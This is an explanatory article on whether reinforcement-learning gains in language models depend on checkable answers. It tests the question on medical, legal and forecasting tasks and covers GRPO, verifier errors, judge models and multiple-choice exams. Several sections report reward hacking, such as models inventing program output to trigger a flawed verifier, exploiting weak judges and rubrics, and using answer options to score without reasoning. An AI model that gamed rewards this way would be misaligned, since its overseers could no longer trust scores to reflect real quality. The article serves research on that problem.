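# Medicine, law and forecasting as tests of whether reinforcement-learning gains depend on checkable answers

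## Why partly checkable domains are informative

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies have applied it heavily to language models since 2024, and the clearest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. Most professional work can't be checked this way, so it matters a good deal whether the gains depend on checkable answers.

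Medicine, law and forecasting fall between fields where answers are easy to check and fields where they can't be checked. A medical exam can be graded against an answer key, unlike a conversation with a patient. Court records show what sentence was handed down, but two good lawyers may disagree about whether an argument is sound. Forecasts can be checked, but only once the outcome is known. These fields can therefore be used to test how far reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers.

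### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of mostly human text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model receives a problem and writes an answer, usually after a long stretch of intermediate reasoning called a chain of thought. A grader returns a number, the reward, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make well-rewarded text more probable and badly rewarded text less so. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to imitate. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way, with rewards only for a correct final answer and a required layout. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

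A raw reward means little by itself. If the model always solves a question, one more correct answer to it carries no news. Algorithms therefore work with an "advantage", a measure of how much better an answer did than the model would be expected to do. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the advantage by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them with one another. The standard method before it used a second model, of about the same size as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's average. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G:

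A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Take four sampled answers to one question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
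| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | none | none |

When one answer in four is right, the algorithm raises the probability of that answer a lot and lowers the probability of each of the other three a little. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the algorithm also lowers the probability of a sensible step inside a wrong answer. Real runs use larger groups. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

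All four rewards in the last row are equal, so there is no difference between answers to learn from. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids this by keeping only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. Some researchers leave the division out for that reason, but Lambert adds that this puts less weight on hard questions where a rare success may be the most useful thing to learn from.

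### Where the reward comes from

The formula works with any source of reward, and three sources recur below. A *verifier* is a program or model that compares an answer with a stored reference answer and returns the reward. A *reward model* is trained on human preferences and scores a whole response without a reference answer. A *rubric reward* is a score based on a weighted list of criteria that a judge model (a language model acting as grader) marks as met or unmet. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness.

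Rubric rewards and verifiable rewards are closely related. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known correct answer", is a verifiable reward. Adding criteria that call for more judgement makes the reward cover more of what makes an answer good, but a judge model then has to decide whether the answer meets them.

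GRPO's normalisation can turn a small error in a judge's scores into a large advantage. Suppose a judge model gives four legal memos scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation about 0.0043, so the first memo's advantage is +1.73, the same as for the only correct answer among four attempts at a mathematics problem. If the extra hundredth of a point was random noise, it will tend to average out over many samples, but a consistent bias will not. Gunjal and colleagues list response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that preference-based reward models tend to pick up. A model that is repeatedly rewarded for length will learn to produce long answers.

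Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of their reasoning training because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale runs. They had no reliable verifier for general tasks such as writing, so they used reward models there. They limited this to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, after finding that longer training on that signal could lead to hacking.

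A verifier that makes no errors can still leave much of what matters unchecked. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medication decision whose soundness depends on whether someone first checked kidney function, allergies and interacting drugs. A reward for naming the right drug is the same whether or not anyone made those checks.

### Own reward and transfer

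*Transfer* is a change in performance on tasks that differ from those rewarded in training. Test tasks of the same kind as the training tasks are in-domain, and those of another kind are out-of-domain. Experimenters decide how different a task must be to count as another kind, and their choice can largely determine the result. *DeepSeekMath* treated the two English problem sets that supplied its training questions as in-domain and all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain, although the other benchmarks in that comparison were also mathematics. By that definition, a rise from 84.6% to 88.8% on a set of Chinese mathematics problems is transfer, but it is not evidence about performance in contract law.

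For a field such as medicine, reinforcement learning raises two questions that need separate answers:

- **Own reward:** does training on medicine's own reward, imperfect as it is, make a model better at medicine?
- **Carry-over:** do gains from training on mathematics reach medicine without any medical reward at all?

Exam answer keys might teach a model a lot of medicine even if practising algebra teaches it none. Alternatively, habits learned from mathematics, such as checking a step and going back, might help with diagnosis even if every medical reward devised so far is too easy to exploit. If a developer trains a model on mathematics and medicine together and its medical score improves, the result doesn't show whether the medical rewards worked or whether the mathematics training transferred. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between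 the prompts a model trains on and the reward it gets for them. Among other things, it finds that gains in open-ended conversation level off far lower when a model is trained with a verifier than with a reward model.

### How the question arose

Much of the debate goes back to September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained at scale to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early version of o1, on difficult open-ended prompts. Human trainers who saw unlabelled responses from both models preferred o1-preview's by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer them on some natural-language tasks.

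One would expect that pattern if reinforcement learning helps only where answers are checkable. Yann Dubois of OpenAI has since said, in an interview that appears in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, that o1-preview and even its successor o3 were still primarily optimised for verifiable rewards, and that training has since moved beyond coding competitions. So the vote is evidence only about one early model and an early training recipe. It also measures preferences, which reflect tone and length as well as quality.

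DeepSeek's results a few months later followed a similar pattern. A stage of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning between two intermediate versions of DeepSeek-R1 raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%, but the AlpacaEval score only from 50.1 to 55.8. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of general requests on which a judge model estimates how often people would prefer the response. The AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 in the last stage, when Guo and colleagues added general-purpose data and preference rewards.

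In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, published in April 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers could grade answers to hard problems automatically, and how much improvement in the auto-graded areas would spill over into everything else. Toner argued that at least one of the answers had to be favourable for rapid progress to continue. Toner guessed that automatic grading would extend to some further domains but cover only a small share of what people want from AI, and that spillover would then be strong enough for small hand-made datasets to cover the rest.

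Toner also gave an example of how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart from outside the company. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, received strong reviews, and OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. OpenAI may have found a way to grade web research at scale, or training in mathematics and code may have left the underlying model needing only a little practice at research. Toner could not tell which, and neither could anyone else without the training details.

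Opinion remains divided. Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* predicted in 2025 that reasoning models would become superhuman in verifiable domains within three years and would also do much better than their predecessors in many domains that are not verifiable. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called verifiability the most predictive feature to look at (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a conference talk that autumn, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argued that AI capabilities would remain extremely uneven. The abstract of Scale AI's 2026 conference talk *New Frontier of AI* contrasted rapid gains where correctness is easy to establish with limited progress where verification is weak or delayed. Scale AI sells training data and evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis.

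### The trouble with comparing mathematics and poetry

Comparing how much models improve at mathematics and at poetry after training would prove very little about whether the gains depend on checkable answers. Toner lists several reasons besides easy grading why reasoning models are good at mathematics and code: step-by-step thinking often helps in both, coding is lucrative, and many people at AI companies are skilled at it. Poetry differs on all of these counts. It is also sometimes checkable, since, as Toner notes, a program can confirm that a poem meets formal constraints.

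OpenAI's figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, show that gains can vary widely by subject even when all answers are graded against a key. From GPT-4o to o1, single-attempt accuracy rose by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. The biology figure is rough because it is based on only about 19 questions. Still, if gains vary this much between sciences graded the same way, a gap between mathematics and verse can't simply be attributed to checkability.

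Medicine, law and forecasting each include tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check, so the two can be compared within one field. A model can pick the right option in an exam question about chest pain, name a diagnosis with no options in view, or advise a worried patient. All three tasks draw on much the same knowledge and vocabulary, and presumably on much the same text from the model's first stage of training. They differ most in how well anyone can grade the result. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several groups base rewards for closed-ended medical questions on direct checks of the answers, while a judge model has become the practical alternative where answers are hard to verify. Legal tasks range from naming the charge a court recorded, which is easy to check, to writing a legal analysis,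 whose quality is harder to grade. Forecasting questions range from next week's election result to questions that will not resolve for ten years.

The match is imperfect because an exam question is shorter than a consultation as well as easier to grade, and it may also be easier to answer. Experimenters need to control for length, format and difficulty as far as possible, but they can't do so completely.

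A more important advantage of these fields is that expert judgement is available, though expensive. A researcher can train a model on a cheap, flawed reward and then pay physicians or lawyers to grade a few hundred answers, or wait for events to settle a forecast. This second check shows whether the model learned the right thing from the reward. In arithmetic the two checks are nearly the same, so comparing them reveals little, and tasks that no one can judge have no second check. Answers in the three fields are also harder to check than in mathematics for different reasons, such as accuracy, cost or delay, so a pattern that held in all three would be harder to attribute to the peculiarities of one.

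### What each outcome would mean for supervision

If training on a field's own imperfect reward works, and expert grading confirms the gain, then supervising models on work that people cannot easily check is largely a matter of building graders good enough to train against and watching for outputs that exploit them. Reference answers and rubrics would then be worth the money spent on them.

If the gains carry over from mathematics, developers get more capable medical and legal models without grading any medicine or law. This saves money but makes the models harder to supervise. Their ability grows in fields where nobody may have built the means to measure it, and training has not rewarded skills specific to the field, such as asking about allergies before prescribing. Nearly all the checking would have to happen after training. Carry-over and training on graded answers within the field could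 also both contribute, in which case a developer could train on mathematics at scale and finish with a small graded set in each field, much as Toner guessed.

If both failed, models would remain far stronger where answers are checkable than where they aren't. Guo and colleagues raise a similar possibility, writing that the lack of a robust feedback mechanism may slow progress on less verifiable problems. People would still supervise work on those problems by demonstration and review, and could do so only as fast as reviewers can work.

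Supervisors should worry most when reward rises during training but expert grades show no matching improvement. In medicine, a panel of physicians can catch this discrepancy if someone pays for the panel. Where no expert can judge the work, the same training would produce the same rise in reward, but there would be no expert grades to compare it with.

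## Grading how checkable a task is

Answers in medicine, law and forecasting are hard to check for different reasons. The common split between verifiable and unverifiable tasks is too coarse to capture these differences, so scoring each component of checkability separately is more useful.

### Wei's argument

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier it is to check the result of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A hard sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Once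 someone has written an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of tests for a program, checking each new attempt is quick.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. It lists five properties that make training easier:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
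4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The reasoning is that a model trained on such a task can go through a great many updates and learn a lot from each.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, few benchmarks contain hard-to-check tasks, and we can't use them to measure how much slower progress on such tasks is. Wei also showcases Google's AlphaEvolve, which is limited as evidence about medicine or law for a different reason. AlphaEvolve searches for the best solution to a single problem, such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. That solution doesn't have to help with any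 other problem, whereas a medical model has to answer questions it has never seen.

### Seven components

| Component | What to measure | Closest property in Wei's list |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Whether there is a stored answer to compare with | None, though Wei mentions answer keys as a way to make checking easier |
| Expert agreement | How often qualified people independently accept the same answer | Objective truth |
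| Error rates | The share of wrong answers the check accepts and of right answers it rejects | Low noise |
| Cost | Money and expert labour per graded answer | Scalable to verify, in part |
| Delay | Time until anyone can grade the answer | Fast to verify |
| Coverage | The share of what makes an answer good that the check takes into account | Low noise, in part |
| Resistance to gaming | How hard it is to earn the reward without giving a good answer | None |

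Wei's low-noise property can fail because a grader misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave out something important. A better grader can help only with the first problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a medical experiment in which the second problem appeared even with a strong judge model. Wrongly credited criteria did not become more common as training went on, but judges comparing the answers without the rubric still preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

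Gaming is the more serious omission, because a check can have all five of Wei's properties on the answers a model gives today and still fail once training has changed those answers. Continuous reward is not among the seven components because it concerns the form of the reward, and Wei points out that averaging many right-or-wrong results gives a continuous score anyway.

One could instead classify tasks by the kind of check they need. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) lists symbolic checks for mathematics, output matching for science questions, execution for code, solvers for engineering and "semantic" checks for healthcare. This classification helps in choosing a tool but doesn't indicate how well the tool works. Giannone and colleagues also warn that parsers and solvers can be fragile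 and expensive at scale, even in well-structured fields.

### What random errors do to the reward

Error rates are the component with the most developed theory. Let r be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability b (the false-negative rate). A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b, so

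expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant a. In a large group where half the answers are right, the expected advantage of a right answer falls from +1.00 to about +0.70, and that of a wrong answer rises from −1.00 to about −0.70, so training still reinforces right answers, but less strongly.

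If a and b add up to 1, the gap is zero and the reward carries no information. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that this held in code-generation experiments, where models learned while the gap was positive, drifted when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, reverse the formula to recover the true reward:

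corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, an accepted answer now counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The correction is therefore unbiased if a and b are known and the errors are random. It also makes individual rewards vary more. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the corrected rewards are +6 and −4, and it would take a great many samples for the average to settle near 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

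The correction has no effect under GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation undoes both. If one answer in a group of four is accepted, its advantage is +1.73 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected reward directly, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They also propose a second method that needs only b, which they estimate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small second verifier. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 43.1% accuracy, compared with 41.1% with an uncorrected rule-based checker.

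Some models tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the experimenters reversed only 30%.

False positives also do more harm than false negatives, and an example suggests why. Suppose a model gets a hard question right one time in ten, and the verifier, as before, accepts wrong answers at a rate of a = 0.1 and rejects right ones at a rate of b = 0.2. Of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 8 of the 10 right ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. More than half of the rewarded answers are therefore wrong, even though the verifier judges 89% of all answers correctly.

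### Errors that depend on what the model writes

Random errors mostly average out over many samples, but if a verifier tends to accept wrong answers that share some feature, such as a stock opening phrase, training makes that feature more common. The false-positive rate then rises because the model produces more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, this effect adds a term to the expected update, equal to the covariance, among answers of equal correctness, between the verifier's verdict and the direction in which each answer pushes the model. Knowing the average values of a and b does not remove this term.

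Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose exact answers a program can compute. With the perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Moderate random errors in the verifier slowed learning but left the final result about the same. Some large systematic errors had the same effect, as long as they were false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and then learned arithmetic. Systematic false positives lowered final accuracy. In one run the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with the perfect verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

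The two words had such different effects because of what came with them. A model can write "Certainly!" and then do the sum properly. The models that learned to write "python" also wrote a short program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage here is the one a perfect verifier would have produced. Common triggers tended to cause collapse when C(t) was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) usually disappeared before causing any damage.

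The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and performance levelled off because almost every answer soon earned the reward. The researchers then halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above or below the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

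Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. If anything similar holds in medicine, a physician panel that grades a small fraction of the training answers could compensate for some flawed rewards but not the worst ones. However, these results come from small models doing arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about medicine.

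Judge models used in practice have these weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response of a single colon, and a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". Cai and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-3B on a small judge model's verdicts lowered its average mathematics score from 12.6% to 8.7%, while training it with a rule-based checker raised the score to 15.9%. They don't establish whether the model had learned to exploit the judge or the judge was too inaccurate.

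### How well judge models compare answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but they reject many correct answers in other subjects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, they accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average and only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Medicine and law have the same problem, since a diagnosis or a legal rule can be worded in many ways. The obvious alternative is a judge model that can see the reference answer.

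In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, later retitled *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how far such judges agree. One of their datasets consists of Chinese school mathematics problems, and the other of college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, with basic medicine and law among the most common. The exam questions were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so that models had to write an answer. Single numbers or expressions that a rule can check fairly easily made up only 60.3% of the reference answers in the mathematics set and 45.4% in the multi-subject set.

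Two judge models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then decided whether answers matched the references. Su and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 in the multi-subject set. If both judges accepted half of all answers, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed on 94% of them. When judges had an expert's answer, they were at least as consistent across dozens of subjects as in mathematics. But the multi-subject figure pools all the subjects, so it is only weak evidence of how consistent judges were in medicine or law.

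Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. The choice of judge still affected training. A model that Su and colleagues trained with the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 62.7% in mathematics, compared with 58.8% for one trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

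In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compared verifiers with human experts. They collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four subjects and had a reasoning model answer them. Two people marked each answer against the reference, and a third reviewed the result. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label when the verifier saw the model's full response.

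| Verifier | Mathematics | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained as a verifier, brief verdict | 83.0 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, general model, brief verdict | 78.4 | 54.6 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, general model, room to reason first | 85.4 | 84.3 | 97.0 | 92.6 |

The trained verifier did worst in mathematics, the standard example of a checkable subject. The four xVerify models that Li and colleagues tested recognised only about 54% to 65% of the correct mathematics answers. The general models had different weak spots, and one of them did little better than chance in biology. A subject's name is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's error rate, although the figures don't show that mathematics is inherently harder to check than chemistry, because the subjects have different questions. VerifyBench has no questions from medicine,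 law or forecasting, so a developer who wants to train on those would have to measure the verifier's error rate there.

### A scorecard for seven tasks

Scores in the table below run from 0 to 3, and in every column a higher score means the task is easier to check. In the resistance column, for example, a 3 means the check is very hard to game. Scores marked with an asterisk are based on published measurements, and the rest are the author's judgement.

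| Task | Reference | Agreement | Errors | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 | 2* | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Medical licensing question | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Open consultation | 1 | 1 | 2* | 1 | 3 | 1* | 1* |
| Naming the applicable statute | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Prison term | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal essay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
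| Yes-or-no forecast | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

**Reference and agreement.** Five of the tasks have an answer key, a court record or, eventually, an outcome. Experts can write criteria or a model answer for a consultation or an essay, but many different responses could be just as good. Experts almost never dispute the answer to a competition problem, and disputes over forecasts are mostly about the question's wording. Licensing exams score 2 because they often ask for the best option and medical guidelines change. More than one statute may fit the facts of a case. Judges disagree about sentences, physicians about advice and lawyers about arguments.

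**Errors.** Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. They also found that a weak judge model marking medical rubrics had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives, measured against a panel of stronger models. By the formula above, the gap between right and wrong is 0.90 for the mathematics checker and 0.83 for the medical judge. The difference is small, so random misgrading can't be the main reason why consultations are harder to train on than mathematics. Comparing exam letters or confirming that an event happened should be more accurate than either. A statute check may reject an equally suitable provision. For prison terms, an exact match rejects nearly every reasonable sentence, while a wide tolerance accepts unreasonable ones. An essay mark may depend on style as much as on law.

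**Effort and delay.** Comparing a short answer with a stored one takes almost no effort. Grading consultations and essays requires experts to write the criteria and a judge model to read long texts. The judge model takes only seconds, but grading a consultation by whether the patient recovered means waiting for that outcome. Similarly, a forecast about next year can't be rewarded until next year.

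**Coverage.** The final answer to a competition problem is a fair guide to the work behind it because a bad derivation rarely ends in the right number. The letter chosen on a multiple-choice exam is a poorer guide because a model can eliminate options, and a statute number or prison term shows no reasoning. The consultation scores 1 because judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in the experiment. A marker who reads a whole essay sees the argument as well as the conclusion. For a forecast, one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability.

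**Resistance to gaming.** It is hard to earn a competition mark without solving the problem. Answer options help an exam-taker guess, a model can name the most common statute, and a forecaster may find ways to score well without much insight. A model predicting prison terms can aim for the middle of whatever range the check accepts. Gaming has been measured for consultations. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not really meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. The essay gets the lowest score because a judge marks it on an impression of long prose, and confident writing can pass for sound law.

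Row totals would be misleading. Naming a statute totals 16 and the forecast 15, but a developer can grade a million statute answers in an afternoon and may have to wait a year to grade the forecast. The individual scores are more useful, for choosing which tasks to compare. Statutes and prison terms come from the same court records and have equal scores for reference answers, cost, delay and coverage. If training worked on statutes but failed on prison terms, the likely causes would be disagreement among judges, errors in the check or gaming.

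## How multiple-choice questions create a checkable answer

A medical licensing question is easier to check than an open consultation, mainly because exam writers have already settled the points on which doctors might disagree and left one correct choice that a machine can mark. A model answering the question only has to do the remaining work, so a higher exam score does not necessarily mean that the model is better at practising medicine.

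### From a judgment to a letter

Question writers start by discarding cases on which experts disagree. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the US medical licensing exam, warns against unclear questions and vague or partly correct options because experts would struggle to agree on the answer (NBME, 2003).

American bar examiners also test for this. Seven committees draft the multiple-choice part of the exam, according to The Bar Examiner's *MBE Test Development*, and new questions first appear unscored among the scored ones. The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* explains that a question must be neither too easy nor too hard, and that candidates who get it right must also tend to do well on the whole exam. Donahue's *Recent Changes in NCBE's Multiple-Choice Examination Programs* adds that pretesting exposes subtle ambiguities the drafters missed.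 A question that split the best candidates evenly would probably fail pretesting, even if it tested something important in practice.

Next, the writers supply the facts. NBME's *Test-Item Writing* recommends keeping the options short, though the description before them, often of a patient, may be fairly long. The writers then choose a fixed set of possible answers, usually four or five, and mark one as correct. In the common "one best answer" format, that answer only has to be better than the others on the list. Washington University in St. Louis' *Writing Assessment Questions* suggests a "cover-up test", which involves hiding the options to see whether a knowledgeable person could still answer.

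A person with type 1 diabetes describes symptoms of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and asks how soon to see a doctor. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on this case and 59 others. When answering in prose, the models all gave much the same advice, which was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings are high or can't be taken. The multiple-choice version offers four answers, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and the answer key is D. The original test also forbids clarifying questions.

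When the models had to answer the patient's message with a letter, all 12 answers were D. When they answered in prose, two judge models chose the letter for each answer. One judge chose D for 3 of the 12 answers and the other for 6. Both chose C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours, for the rest. A physician who reviewed two prose answers, one to this case and one to a similar asthma case, agreed with C and considered the advice safe.

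*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) quotes a question about whether a state court should look to federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment. In practice, this might begin with a client who has lost in one court and wants to sue again in another, and the lawyer has to notice that the first judgment may block the second suit. The exam question names that issue for the candidate. Each option also pairs an answer with a reason, and two options can both begin "State law, because", so the candidate has to recognise a good reason but doesn't have to construct one.

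| What the exam writer settles | Judgment removed from the diabetes case | Judgment removed from the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Whether same-day care would also be acceptable | Whether a court could reasonably go the other way |
| Facts | What to ask and what to measure first | What the first court decided, and on what grounds |
| Candidate answers | Making a plan that depends on the next reading | Spotting the issue and finding arguments for each side |
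| Correct answer | Weighing a needless emergency visit against a missed emergency | Judging how strong the case is and whether to sue at all |

Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, note a drawback of multiple-choice questions, which is that doctors in real life have no list of choices. But they add that machines can't easily mark written answers, so it is impractical to use them to test many students on a whole curriculum.

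### How much the options are worth

Raman and colleagues measured how much language models gain from seeing answer options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in subjects including general knowledge, science, economics, mathematics and medicine. Some benchmarks were originally multiple-choice, while others were free-text and had options added later. The researchers kept the questions and correct answers the same and changed how the questions were presented.

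| What the model received | What it did |
|---|---|
| Options without the question | Reasoned, then chose |
| Question without options | Reasoned, then wrote an answer |
| Question and options together | Reasoned, then chose |
| Question first, options afterwards | Reasoned about the question, then chose, where possible without further reasoning |
| Options including "no other option is correct" | Reasoned, then chose, with or without the question |

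Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. The difference was larger for reasoning models, which always write a chain of thought before answering. A benign explanation, that the model works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

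Guessing also helps a model that has options, so Raman and colleagues subtract its effect. Let A_MC be accuracy with options, A_FT accuracy in free text and k the number of options. Their exploitation gap is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

To see where this comes from, imagine a model that uses the options only to guess. It answers a share A_FT of the questions unaided and guesses on the rest, so with options it scores A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. The exploitation gap is the real score minus that one. Take four options, 90% accuracy with them and 60% without. The guesser would score 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70, and the formula gives

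E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20

In other words, 20 answers in every 100 are correct beyond what free-text ability and luck would produce.

"Exploitation" is a harsh name for some of this, because ruling out wrong diagnoses takes medical knowledge. If the model could rule out two of the four options whenever it couldn't produce the answer itself, it would score 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80, for a gap of 0.10. The largest possible gap also shrinks as free-text scores rise. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text, so with four options its gap could not exceed 0.17 even if it answered every multiple-choice question correctly. A small gap in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the options.

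Results on the options-only test are harder to explain by partial knowledge of the answer, because the model never sees the question. Most models still beat chance, and the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning model. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. The options generally gave away more in benchmarks originally written as multiple choice than in those converted to that format, which is a concern for exams. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably prevent this. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, with up to ten options instead of four. After an adjustment for the number of options, reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's.

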